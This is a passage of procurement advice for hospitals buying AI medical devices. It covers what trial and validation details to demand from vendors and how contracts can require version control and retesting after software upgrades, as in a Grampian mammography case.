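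Hospitals can set stricter conditions than the regulator. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who co-wrote the trial count, recommends that buyers ask vendors what the trial's registration number and main measure are, whether the patients in the validation study resemble their own, and who was excluded. Trials of AI devices almost universally left out children, and a third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant women, although both groups come to emergency departments.

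For most radiology products, the vendor will have no registration number to give. A hospital can then ask for the details that the FDA's draft guidance recommends putting on the label: the test sites, the number of patients, the reference standard, the compatible scanners, the results for each subgroup and the known limitations. It can make these details a condition of purchase without waiting for the guidance to become final.

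The contract should also cover what happens after installation. Abulibdeh and colleagues want hospitals to keep an approved list of AI tools, as they do for drugs, and to track how each one performs. They also call for strict version control and for agreed events that trigger a new test. For a mammography program, these events should include upgrades to the program and to the X-ray machine's software, since an upgrade to the machine's software made the program's threshold unsuitable in Grampian. A hospital can't apply such a retesting rule if the vendor won't allow a silent trial before purchase or won't say when it changes the model.
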